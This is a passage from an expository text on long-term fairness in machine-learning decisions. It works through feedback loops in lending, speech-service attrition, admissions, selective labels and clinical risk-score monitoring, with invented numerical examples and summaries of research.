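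The process can settle on an unfair result. Suppose 5% of Blue borrowers and 6% of Green borrowers would default at a standard interest rate. The lender charges more when it predicts more defaults, and every predicted percentage point adds half a point to the actual default rate. If it first predicts 5% and 6%, the actual rates are 7.5% and 9%. After it retrains on these, the next rates are 8.75% and 10.5%. The rates eventually settle at 10% and 12%, which doubles the original gap between the groups. For a model that predicts an average by minimising squared error, curvature and smoothness are equal, so the process settles if the sensitivity is below 1. Here it is 0.5, well within that limit.

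At this fixed point the lender's predictions match the default rates exactly, so an accuracy audit would find nothing wrong. Yet both groups default twice as often as they would have at the standard rate, and the gap between them has doubled. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the default rates would settle at 25% and 30%. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which best fits the data it produces, from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss once its own effects are included, but neither definition refers to groups.

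The condition is also hard to check in practice. Sensitivity depends on how people respond, and a developer may have no data on that before launch. The losses of large neural networks generally lack the required curvature. A system that fails the condition may still settle, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is more useful as a guide to making retraining less volatile, for example by weakening the link between a prediction and its consequences. Adding a penalty that keeps the model's parameters from moving far also helps, but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

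### Users who leave when a model serves them badly

Sometimes the balanced state is itself unstable. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied such a case in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their model is about services such as speech recognition or autocomplete, whose users can walk away. For each group,

next size = present size × retention rate + new arrivals

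A group's retention rate falls as the model's error on that group rises. The developer retrains on data from the people who remain, so a group that has shrunk has less influence on the next model. That model may serve the group worse, and more of its members then leave.

An invented example shows when a small difference will keep growing. A speech recogniser has Northern and Southern users, and each group gains 1,000 new users every month. The proportion of a group's users who leave each month equals the group's error rate, which is 5% plus 60% of the square of the other group's share of users. With 5,000 users in each group, both error rates are 20%, so each group loses 1,000 users a month and gains 1,000, and the group sizes stay at a fixed point.

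If the Northern group instead has 5,100 users and the Southern group has 4,900, Northern error falls to 19.4% and Southern error rises to 20.6%. Although the Northern group is larger, it loses fewer users, about 990 compared with 1,010, and the gap between the groups widens by about 10% a month at first.

| Month | Northern users | Southern users | Northern error | Southern error | Overall error |
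|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 | 4,900 | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| 20 | 5,700 | 4,400 | 16% | 24% | 20% |
| 40 | 9,100 | 2,600 | 8% | 41% | 15% |
| Eventually | 18,200 | 1,800 | 6% | 54% | 10% |

In this example, the balanced state is unstable because a 1% increase in a group's share of users reduces its error by more than 1%. If error responded less strongly, the larger group would lose more people in total and the gap would close. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for stability with any number of groups, which depends on how strongly retention responds to error and how strongly each group's error responds to the mix of training data.

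Overall error, shown in the last column of the table, halves while the Southern users' service collapses, so anyone who monitors only the average would miss the problem. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) explains that in the retention model, a badly served group counts for less in the overall accuracy as it shrinks, so overall accuracy can improve. The company in the example also doubles its users, so its commercial figures would give it no reason to look for a problem.

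Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy that uses a form of distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas their method minimises the worst average loss that any group above a chosen minimum size could have. It works without data on who belongs to which group. In practice, it gives no weight to examples on which the model already does well enough and extra weight to those with the largest losses. If this keeps the worst-off group's loss low enough, the group retains enough members to stay above the minimum size, and the same protection applies in the next round.

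In the invented example, suppose worst-case training kept both groups' error at 22% regardless of the mix of users. Any difference in size between the groups would then shrink by 22% a month, and each group would settle at about 4,500 users. Southern users would fare far better than in the unbalanced outcome, but the company would have fewer than half as many users in total.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on autocomplete for tweets in African American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers tried the autocomplete systems and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using them. Worst-case training raised both measures for the minority dialect. The researchers inferred long-run user numbers from these answers and did not observe people leaving over many months. The method also gives extra weight to examples with large losses. These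 may come from a neglected group, but they may also be mislabelled or unpredictable, and giving those extra weight makes the model worse for everyone.

### Gaps that start by chance

In all of these examples, the groups differ at the start, for instance because of a biased score or 200 extra users. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when there is no initial difference. They model two equally large groups competing for college places. Each person is a "high type", with good prospects, or a "low type". The college admits high types first, then fills any spare places with low types. Within each type, people from both groups have the same chance of admission. Admitted people become or remain high types with probability p. Rejected high types keep their status with a smaller probability q, while rejected low types stay low. The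 next generation starts from the resulting mix.

Under these rules the average gap shrinks to zero over time. If there are places for 30% of the population and p is 0.9, both groups end up with 27% high types from any starting point. Once there are spare places, the carry-over is p multiplied by the proportion of low types whom the college rejects. Near the fixed point this is 0.86, so a gap halves in about five generations. An old advantage lasts longer when the college is better at securing people's futures. If p is 0.99, the carry-over is 0.986 and halving takes about 48 generations.

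The groups become more equal mainly when there are more places than high types, because the group that is behind has more low types to fill the spare places. While high types outnumber places, both groups' shares of high types change by the same factor. For example, if one group starts with 10% high types and the other with 70%, and q is 0.4, the shares after two generations are about 7% and 48%, which is still a ratio of one to seven.

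The gap averages zero, but it rarely stays there, because each admitted person succeeds or fails partly by luck, and in small populations the luck doesn't even out. With places for 10% of the population and about 100 people in each group, the largest gap within 100 generations was typically around half of what it would be if one group had all the high types. With about 10 people in each group, it came close to that extreme. The gap in an ordinary generation is smaller than these maximums. Still, parity at one audit doesn't guarantee parity at the next. Pokharel and colleagues give promotions and small fellowships as real settings where numbers are low enough for this to matter, but at a large university, chance alone would have very little effect on the gap.

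The outcome changes when the leading group gets a small benefit. In the second version of the model, its rejected members have a slightly better chance of being high types in the next round, for instance because successful relatives and friends help them find work. Pokharel and colleagues call this an affinity advantage, and it goes to whichever group happens to pull ahead first.

Solving their equations with p at 0.9, q at 0 and places for 30% of the population gives the following long-run results.

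| Affinity advantage (percentage points) | High types in leading group | High types in trailing group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 20% |
| 15 | 60% | 0% |

An advantage of one point produces a lasting gap of about five points. The carry-over is below 1, so the gap doesn't grow without limit, but every generation adds new bias before the old gap has faded. At 15 points or more, the trailing group loses its place in the college altogether. These figures are based on averages and assume that the same group stays ahead. In a small population with a very weak advantage, chance could occasionally put the trailing group ahead.

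The pattern also appeared in a more detailed simulation, with 500 people in each group and ability as a continuous score. The groups split admissions almost evenly when there was no affinity advantage. When the advantage averaged 0.06 standard deviations of initial ability, the leading group got about 60% of places. At 0.24 or more, it often got over 70%. Adding places narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

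Evaluators can also give the leading group an advantage. Siniscalchi and Veronesi (2026) model academics who evaluate new researchers and favour those who resemble themselves. The two groups of researchers are equally productive and the evaluators ignore group membership, but mild differences between the groups in other characteristics are enough to preserve the imbalance in favour of whichever group was dominant at first. Mentoring reduces the imbalance but increases the loss of talent among researchers from the other group. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that machine learning could have a similar effect if many institutions use similar algorithms that specialise in serving the same populations, though they did not simulate this.

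### When feedback closes a gap

Feedback often narrows a gap. It did so with the spare college places, and in Pagan and colleagues' simulation, where a video platform underestimated one group's interest until clicks corrected the estimate. In both cases, the group that is behind gets more of something useful, such as places or informative data, because it is behind. In the policing urn, by contrast, the area that already had the most records got more patrols and so more new records.

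Predictions can also reduce the outcomes they predict, as with the hospital that gave extra care to patients likely to deteriorate. Suppose that, without this care, 20% of one group of patients and 10% of another would have complications, and that each percentage point of predicted risk leads to enough extra care to lower the actual rate by half a point. In the first year the rates fall to 10% and 5%. After the hospital retrains the model on those figures, the rates rise to 15% and 7.5%. They then fall and rise by smaller and smaller amounts until they settle at about 13.3% and 6.7%. The gap between the groups is then a third smaller than it would have been without the model.

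If the care were more effective, the retraining would work less well. If each point of predicted risk led to care that prevented a full point of complications, there would be no complications in the first year. The retrained model would then predict no risk, the hospital would withdraw the extra care, and complications would return to 20% and 10%. This cycle would repeat every two years for as long as the hospital retrained on the raw outcomes without recording who had received the care.

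## Forecasting the effect of a rule before release

The calculations in the last section started from an assumption about how people respond to decisions. To forecast what a real decision rule will do, a developer has to state what each decision does to the person it affects and then add up the results. Lending is the most closely studied case, because a loan has clear outcomes and credit scores record some of its effects.

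### A forecast for one round of lending

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues set out a model that many later forecasts build on. A lender ranks the applicants in each group by credit score and approves everyone above a cut-off, which can differ between the groups. In their main test, repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A rejected applicant's score stays the same. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in score is

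75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive when p is above two-thirds. Suppose also that a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. Counting the earnings from one repaid loan as 1, the expected profit is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

The lender's expected profit is positive only when p is above four-fifths. When p is between two-thirds and four-fifths, a loan raises the borrower's score on average but loses the lender money. Below two-thirds, it also lowers the borrower's score on average.

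The next table applies these formulas to an invented group of 1,000 Green applicants. The last two columns show what happens if the lender approves everyone down to that row.

| Chance of repaying | Green applicants | Score change per loan | Profit per loan | Approval rate | Change in Green's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | +52.5 | +0.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | 200 | +7.5 | −0.5 | 40% | +12.0 |
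| 50% | 300 | −37.5 | −1.5 | 70% | +0.75 |
| 30% | 300 | −82.5 | −2.5 | 100% | −24.0 |

Plotting the last column against the approval rate gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It rises while the next borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds, then falls. A lender interested only in profit would stop at a 20% approval rate, which raises Green's average score by 10.5 points. The curve peaks at 40% and drops back to 10.5 points at about 44%. Above that rate, Green does worse than under the profit-maximising lender, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. The curve reaches zero at about 71%. Above that rate, Green's average score falls, which they call active harm.

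### How equal approval rates can lower scores

Under demographic parity, the lender can still choose the common approval rate. Suppose 80% of Blue applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a fairness rule, the lender would approve 80% of Blue applicants and 20% of Green applicants. Under demographic parity, the most profitable common rate depends on how many Blue applicants there are.

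| Blue applicants | Most profitable common rate | Change in Green's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 4,000 | 70% | +0.75 |
| 9,000 | 80% | −7.5 |

With 9,000 Blue applicants, raising the common approval rate by one percentage point adds 90 good Blue borrowers, who earn the lender 45, and 10 Green borrowers, who cost it at most 25. The lender therefore keeps raising the rate until it runs out of good Blue applicants, and by then it is lending to Green applicants with a 30% chance of repaying. With only 2,000 Blue applicants, the same rule takes Green to the top of its outcome curve, but half of the good Blue applicants lose their loans. Demographic parity can thus help a group, cause relative harm or cause active harm, and the smaller group is more at risk.

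Equal opportunity is more cautious in this example. With 9,000 Blue applicants, the lender would approve 70% of Green and 76% of Blue, and Green's average would rise by 0.75 points, which is still relative harm. Liu and colleagues prove that neither rule is better in all cases, and that equal opportunity can make a lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit.

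A test of the model used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and treated 18% of the population as Black and 82% as white. When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, and none of the rules caused active harm. A forecast for one lender may therefore be wrong for another that has the same applicants and fairness rule but different losses from default.

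The reassuring result for profit maximisation assumes that the ratio of loss from default to gain from repayment is higher for the lender than for the borrower. If a default cost the lender less than twice what a repaid loan earned, perhaps because the interest rate was very high, some loans would make money while lowering borrowers' scores. The result also assumes accurate credit scores. If the scores underestimate a group's ability to repay, the lender approves too few of its members, and a fairness rule is more likely to help them.

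Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct alternative, in which the lender raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as it can without losing more than a set amount of profit. In the first table, this would mean approving 40% of Green applicants and giving up all profit on Green loans. The proposal relies entirely on an accurate forecast of how loans affect borrowers.

### Simulating many rounds

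A one-round forecast leaves out how the lender responds after its decisions have changed the population. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Fairness is not Static*, using a simulation tool that Srinivasan describes. They took simple models of lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention from earlier research, and ran them with decision-makers that kept learning from the results. They concluded that static and single-step analyses give an incomplete picture of long-term consequences.

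Running a model for many rounds can also expose its weak points. In the lending model, a rejected applicant's score never changes, so a borrower who falls below the cut-off after one default can never borrow again. Suppose 200 borrowers each have a 10% chance of defaulting in every round, and any default takes them below the cut-off. Only about 70 would still be getting loans after ten rounds. A realistic forecast needs to include some way for borrowers to become eligible again, such as the removal of old defaults from credit records.

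People may also respond in ways that the credit score does not capture. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who may stop applying after repeated unjust rejections or after seeing how the lender treats their peers. A forecast based only on score changes would leave out this sampling loop, which is like the one in the Eutopia simulation.

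Since nobody knows all of these responses in advance, a developer can simulate a range of them. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. The developer lists the options they control, such as the type of model, and the uncertain facts about the world, such as the number of points lost after a default. The tool takes a combination of these settings and simulates the system many times, with different random events, until the average result is stable. It repeats this for other combinations, then fits a regression to find which settings account for most of the growth in unfairness.

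She and her colleagues tried it on three systems. One of them, the opioid system, scores patients' risk of addiction, and doctors use the scores when deciding what to prescribe.

| System | Combinations | Measure of unfairness | Average change | Most influential setting | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Gap in approval rates between racial groups | Up 3.2% | Lender's decision rule | 77% |
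| Opioid risk | 168 | Gap in average risk score between men and women | 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | Differences in police allocation between districts | 0.7% to 21.5% | Chance of discovering crimes outside hot spots | 69% |

A developer can use these rankings to decide where to direct effort. In the opioid case, the choice between two types of model mattered far more than the uncertainty about how patients and doctors respond. In the policing case, the two settings with a clear effect were both discovery rates, so a police department would learn more from measuring those than from debating how far a hot spot's influence extends. The search can also be quick. In the lending case, 33 well-chosen combinations produced a ranking similar to the one from all 768, in six minutes rather than 2.3 hours.

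The lending analysis, however, ranks settings by the largest increase in the gap since the start, so a rule whose gap goes from 20 points to 21 looks better than one whose gap goes from 5 to 10. When She and colleagues report that a profit-maximising lender does better on long-term fairness than one that follows equal opportunity, they are describing the gap's growth, not its size. The rankings also depend on the ranges the developer enters. In the lending case, the default cost ranged from 16 to 40 points, far below the 150 that Liu and colleagues used. A wider range might have made this setting look more important.

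She and colleagues did not check the simulations against real deployments, but show that their conclusions agree with those of Liu and colleagues on lending and Ensign and colleagues on policing. This agreement is weak support, because they drew on those studies to build the simulations.

### When a fairer rule costs the lender less

In the one-round model, the lender always loses money by lending to people below its break-even point. Such loans can become profitable when the model includes later applications. Suppose a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying, so the first loan makes no profit on average. If repayment raises that chance to 88%, the next loan will earn 0.4 on average. If the borrower defaults, the lender can reject the next application and lose nothing more. Approving this borrower is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in the next round, compared with 0 for rejecting them.

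The benefit shrinks as the lender goes further below its break-even point. For someone with a 78% chance of repaying, the first loan loses 0.1, but the next is worth about 0.23 if repayment again adds eight percentage points. For someone with a 70% chance, the first loan loses 0.5, and the lender would not want to lend again even after repayment.

Valdrighi and colleagues (November 2026) use this idea to explain when a rule that gives fairness little weight stops being a good compromise after deployment. Fairness here means reducing the rejection rate of the group that is rejected more often, and its weight runs from 0 to 1. The rule stops being a good compromise if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in after rejection.

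In the tests on US credit scores, a default took away 150 points and a rejection took away 50. When repayment added 75 points, the smallest weight worth choosing was about 0.19, which lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580. When repayment added 150 points, that weight was about 0.27 and the cut-off was about 550. The cut-off for white applicants did not change.

The result was different when fairness meant equal rejection rates. The lender could then also narrow the gap by rejecting more white applicants. In the simulation, it raised their cut-off from about 600 to 700. The losses on this larger group outweighed the gains on Black borrowers, and the lender's costs were lowest when it gave no weight to fairness.

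These comparisons count only the lender's costs on the changed population. They leave out the cost of the first loans, such as the 0.1 lost on the borrower with a 78% chance, so they do not prove that the lender recovers the full cost of a fairer rule. They also cover only one round of change.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that if a lender's costs depend on how accurately it classifies applicants, those costs can fall because borrowers are doing worse. Suppose a lender rejects someone with a 50% chance of repaying. The rejection has a 50% chance of being a mistake. If an earlier loan has pushed that person into default and cut their chance of repaying to 20%, the chance that the rejection is a mistake also falls to 20%.

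Researchers ran an extreme simulation in which defaults lowered borrowers' scores and nothing raised them. As the weight on fairness increased, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell while the lender's accuracy improved. When the researchers counted only the costs of loans made, the apparent benefit to the lender disappeared. A forecast should therefore separately report what happens to borrowers, even when the lender's results and a fairness measure both improve.

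### The case for designing a rule once

The strongest argument for one-shot design is that a developer can sometimes prove what the long-run effect of a fixed rule will be. Suppose everyone has either good or poor credit, and 5% of people with good credit lose it in each round. Blue applicants with poor credit repay 80% of the time, and repayment gives them good credit. If the lender approves 25% of Blue applicants with poor credit, then 25% × 80% = 20% of those with poor credit gain good credit in each round. The proportion of Blue applicants with good credit settles at 20/(20 + 5), or 80%, where equal numbers gain and lose good credit.

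Green applicants with poor credit repay only 60% of the time, so the lender approves a third of them, and again 20% move up. Green also settles at 80%, wherever it started. The carry-over is 0.75, so the gap between the groups shrinks by a quarter each round without any change to the lender's rule.

*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) extends this idea to more complicated systems. The method relies on a theorem about Markov chains, which are systems where the next state depends only on the present one. If people can eventually move from any state to any other, and don't go round in a fixed cycle, the population approaches the same final distribution from every starting point. The method searches for a fixed rule whose final distribution meets a chosen target, such as the highest profit with an equal opportunity gap of at most one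 percentage point. If the probabilities of moving between states are known and constant, the population is certain to approach that target under the rule.

Forecasting a rule's effect before release has practical advantages over correcting the rule repeatedly. A loan can last 30 years, and common datasets record reoffending only after two years, so a developer who waits for outcomes before each update will learn slowly. Frequent updates can also give two people with the same record different decisions because they applied at different times, which may damage trust. With a fixed rule, the developer can examine the whole forecast before the rule affects anyone. In simulations with credit data, Rateike and colleagues' fixed rule was much steadier than rules retrained every round to meet a short-term goal.

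A second argument for committing to a rule is that short-term results can make a good rule look bad. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang define the price of fairness as the largest share of the maximum possible profit that a lender can lose by following a fairness rule. Their rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the lender's decisions. Over a single round, this share can approach 100% as the permitted gap approaches zero, even if the groups start out almost identical.

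They find that a simple investment policy can cost the lender very little over many rounds. The lender approves everyone whose score it expects to rise, including people it expects to lose money on at first. In Liu and colleagues' model, this means lending to anyone with at least a two-thirds chance of repaying. These borrowers' scores drift upwards until most reach the maximum, where they are most profitable. The policy can also use one cut-off for both groups, whereas separate cut-offs may face legal challenges in lending.

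Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy reduced the gap in average scores and earned more in total than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit. The investment policy works only if the lender can absorb the early losses. A manager who reviewed it after a few rounds might cancel it just before it began to pay off.

### Testing the case against unknown dynamics

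Both arguments are weaker when the developer has to estimate how people respond. Suppose Green applicants with poor credit repay 45% of the time, rather than the estimated 60%. The lender still approves a third of them, but now only 15% move up each round. Green settles at 75% with good credit, while Blue reaches 80%. The fixed rule is still certain to reach a steady state, but it is the wrong one, and nothing in the rule will correct it.

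Rateike and colleagues tested this problem with data on 5,278 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The data don't show how people change after a decision, so the researchers simulated a history and tried to learn the dynamics from it. They aimed for an equal opportunity gap of at most 0.01.

| How they found the rule | Final gap | Total gap over 200 rounds | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
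| True dynamics known | 0.009 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Estimated once from past data | 0.070 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| Estimated from past data, then updated with new data for ten rounds | 0.010 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| Learned from scratch during use | 0.080 | 15.4 | 8.3 |

The one-shot rule missed its target by a factor of seven. The true dynamics stayed constant, so the error came entirely from too little data. A real system would also face changing conditions. Ten rounds of updates almost eliminated the error but reduced total utility by about 4%. Learning from scratch gave the worst results, so these figures do not support skipping the forecast and relying on correction. The best realistic approach used past data to choose a good starting rule and then updated it.

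The investment policy also depends on knowing how a loan affects a borrower's score. If a default took away 300 points instead of 150, borrowers would need a four-fifths chance of repaying to gain on average. The loans that the lender had regarded as investments, made to people with a chance of repaying between two-thirds and four-fifths, would then lose the lender money and lower borrowers' scores on average.

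Jabbari and Wang's proofs use even stronger assumptions. In one, the lender updates scores after every loan. If the advantaged group leads by 10 points on a 100-point scale, everyone the lender might invest in must have a chance of default below 10% divided by a large constant. In Liu and colleagues' model, the people in whom a lender would invest default 20% to 33% of the time. The other proof allows more defaults, but the lender must make many loans to each person before updating their score. On a scale where repayment adds one point and default takes away two, a plan for 100 rounds would require roughly 70 loans per person between updates. The simulation did well without meeting the first proof's assumptions, but it still used a known relationship between scores and repayment.

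Outside events also complicate long forecasts. Rateike and colleagues distinguish a one-time shock to people's circumstances from a change in how those circumstances evolve. In the invented example, if a one-off subsidy or a brief recession changes Green's credit records, the group will still return to 80% with good credit under the fixed rule. If a lasting downturn raises the share of Green borrowers who lose good credit from 5% to 10% a round, the group will settle at 67%. Liu and colleagues limited their model to one round partly because designers usually know when they will next evaluate a system and perhaps redesign it. They add that over longer periods, background economic conditions might plausibly outweigh the effect of the lender's choices.

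A forecast is still useful when its long-run prediction is doubtful, because it also predicts what should happen in the first round. In the Green example, the lender expects 200 out of 1,000 applicants with poor credit to move up. If only 150 do, the shortfall is about four times the typical random variation, so the lender can tell after one round that an assumption was wrong, without waiting for the groups to settle at different levels. A lender that expects to lose money at first can likewise check whether early borrowers are repaying and improving as forecast, and keep the policy going if they are.

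## Choosing what to measure when outcomes are late or missing

To check a forecast against what happens after release, a developer has to choose which harm to measure, the groups to compare, the type of comparison, the period it covers and the records it uses. Any of these choices can hide a growing gap. In the Eutopia simulation, for example, the approval rates left out the women who had stopped applying. To include them, a lender would have to divide approvals by the number of eligible people in each group, not the number of applicants.

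| What to measure | Lending example | When the lender knows it | How close it is to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Who applies, and with what credit scores | At once | Distant, since a change may be harmless |
| Decisions | Approvals and interest rates | At once | Fairly close, but a gap may reflect a real difference in risk |
| Errors | Loans that default, and rejections of people who would have repaid | Months or years for defaults, usually never for rejections | Close, if the lender can see both kinds |
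| Later outcomes | Borrowers' debts, credit scores and wealth | Years | Closest, but many other things affect them |

Inputs and decisions can give an early warning, but the lender needs later outcomes to find out whether borrowers ended up worse off. It can use an early sign, such as a missed payment in the first 90 days, as a stand-in for default. Before relying on that sign, the lender should use data from old loans to check that the sign predicts default about equally well in each group.

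Late outcomes also make it easy to compare loans of different ages by mistake. Suppose 1% of each group's original loans default every month. If Blue's loans are 20 months old and Green's are five months old, 20% of Blue's loans have defaulted but only 5% of Green's. The lender should compare the groups' default rates at the same loan age.

Measuring the gap in approval rates over a longer period makes the estimate less noisy but slower to reflect changes. With 1,000 applicants per group each month and approval rates near 50%, the monthly gap has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way. Pooling 12 months reduces this to 1.3 points. But if the gap is widening by half a point a month, the 12-month average will be 2.75 points below the current gap.

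### Comparisons that disagree

Even with complete records, different comparisons can lead to opposite corrections. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 three-year loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. It did not rely on gaps in approval or interest rates, because these may reflect real differences in default risk.

Default rates among approved borrowers can mislead too. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Half of the approved Blue borrowers have a 2% risk and half have 8%, so 5% default. Only a quarter of the approved Green borrowers have a 2% risk and the rest have 8%, so 6.5% default. The lender applied the same rule to everyone, but the higher default rate may make it look more lenient towards Green.

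Coots and colleagues compared the lender's profits instead. If the lender sets interest rates that match each borrower's risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. This suggests that Black borrowers and men paid relatively little interest for their risk. The researchers could not see the platform's risk scores, so they built a similar model from the same data. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's.

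In their simulation, adding race and gender to the model corrected these errors. It also lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. (US law would forbid a lender to use such a model.) The change would look like progress to someone monitoring profits but a new harm to someone monitoring access to credit. The profit test also can't detect unfair rejections, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random but charged the rest correctly would pass. It also doesn't measure what happens to borrowers, who may be worse off after defaulting on a cheap loan.

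### Outcomes that exist only for approved applicants

Selective labels can make a large gap disappear from a lender's records. In this invented example, the lender can't observe the rows marked "hidden".

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 500 | 250 |
| Approved and repaid | 450 | 225 |
| Repayment rate among approved | 90% | 90% |
| Rejected, would have repaid (hidden) | 250 | 275 |
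| All who would repay (hidden) | 700 | 500 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay (hidden) | 64% | 45% |

Approved Blue and Green borrowers repay at the same rate. Among all applicants, 70% of Blue and 50% of Green would repay, a gap of 20 points. The equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in approval rates among applicants who would repay, is 19 points. The lender can't calculate it from approved borrowers alone, because their approval rate is 100% in both groups whatever the lender does.

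*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this result for equal opportunity. It also shows that for two other measures, the share of each group who would succeed and the share who get the right decision, a zero gap among accepted people does not guarantee a zero gap overall. A program trained to reduce the gap among accepted people may therefore learn to make decisions that hide the overall gap.

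A common remedy is to predict the missing outcomes. For the share of applicants who would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in these predictions affect the result:

measured gap = true gap + (Blue's rejection rate × Blue's prediction error) − (Green's rejection rate × Green's prediction error)

The prediction error is the average overestimate of repayment among rejected applicants. In the example, the lender rejects 50% of Blue and 75% of Green. If the predictor is 10 points too optimistic about both groups, the measured gap is 20 + 5 − 7.5 = 17.5 points. The error affects Green more because the lender must predict a larger share of Green's outcomes. If the predictor were accurate for Blue and about 27 points too optimistic for Green, the measured gap would be zero.

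Under the formula, the true gap stays within 5 points if the measured gap and the distortion from prediction errors each stay within 2.5 points. Equal opportunity requires a stricter version of this condition. The lender can't observe prediction errors among rejected applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate a limit on those errors from people approved in earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble the people now being rejected.

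Their method, SELLF, trains a decision rule and a predictor together. It penalises the rule when the measured gap is too large, and when the people the rule rejects differ too much from those it has approved. The second penalty encourages the lender to approve some uncertain applicants and learn from the results. The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations based on real data, with a target disparity of 0.05.

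| Simulation | What should be equal | Learner seeking only reward | Fairness method shown the hidden outcomes | SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approval rate among people who would repay | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bail | Share of correct decisions | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Places on an exam preparation course | Share who would pass the exam | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the lending simulation, three existing fairness methods that used only approved borrowers' outcomes ended with disparities of 0.30 to 0.41. The gap in the data they used was always zero, so they had nothing to correct. SELLF ended with a much smaller disparity but gained about 60% less money than the profit-seeking lender. Both started with 1,000 units, and SELLF finished with 1,246 while the profit-seeking lender finished with about 1,625. On the exam course, no method met the target, because students' starting points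 had more influence than the decisions did.

SELLF requires that every kind of applicant it might reject had some chance of approval in the past. If a lender has never approved anyone with a very low score, its records contain no evidence about such people. When the researchers broke this condition by rejecting everyone whose chance of approval was below 25%, the method still worked fairly well, with a lending disparity of 0.05.

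A lender could also approve a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. Suppose it approved 40 of the 750 rejected Green applicants in the example, of whom 37% would repay. Its estimate of the group's repayment rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With the costs used in Liu and colleagues' model, the lender would lose about 87 units on those 40 loans, compared with the 125 it earns on all its other Green loans. The 40 borrowers' credit scores would also fall by 67.5 points on average. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off would cost less and harm fewer people, but it would provide little evidence about applicants further down.

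### Treatment that hides a score's mistakes

Valdrighi and colleagues assume that a decision doesn't change the outcome it reveals, but medical decisions are usually meant to change the outcome. For example, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors are more likely to give antibiotics to the patients it identifies, and a study found that the system reduced deaths in hospital. But when treatment prevents septic shock, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

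Suppose a score flags 100 patients as high-risk and correctly predicts that 40 of them would have a complication without treatment. Treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk from 40% to 10%. If doctors treat 90 of the 100, about nine of the treated patients and four of the ten untreated patients will have a complication. The score predicted 40 complications and only about 13 happened, so it appears to overestimate risk threefold.

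One seemingly simple option is to look only at untreated patients, because treatment has not changed their outcomes. Doctors treat none of the unflagged patients. In the next table, an error is an untreated flagged patient who has no complication or an unflagged patient who has one.

| Situation | Flagged patients treated | Complications among unflagged patients | Error rate among untreated patients |
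|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | None | 5% | 10.5% |
| Doctors come to trust the score | 90% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Doctors trust the score, but it now misses twice as many complications | 90% | 10% | 10.5% |

In the second row, the score is no better, but the error rate falls by almost half because doctors have removed most of the hard cases from the data. In the third row, the score misses twice as many complications as at launch, but the error rate is the same as it was then. If doctors later lost trust in a score that hadn't changed, the error rate would climb from 5.6% to 10.5% and could set off a false alarm.

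Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, warn that tracking the plain error rate can significantly delay detection. When they simulated a change in doctors' trust, this method instead produced far too many false alarms.

Their solution is to compare predicted and actual risk among untreated patients who received the same prediction. In the example, 40% of untreated flagged patients and 5% of unflagged patients have complications, no matter how many flagged patients the doctors treat. A change in either figure would suggest that the score has become less accurate. The comparison works if at least one of two assumptions holds.

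- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If doctors also consider other recorded facts, such as age, the comparison can take those into account. The assumption fails if they pick out the sickest patients using impressions that nobody records.
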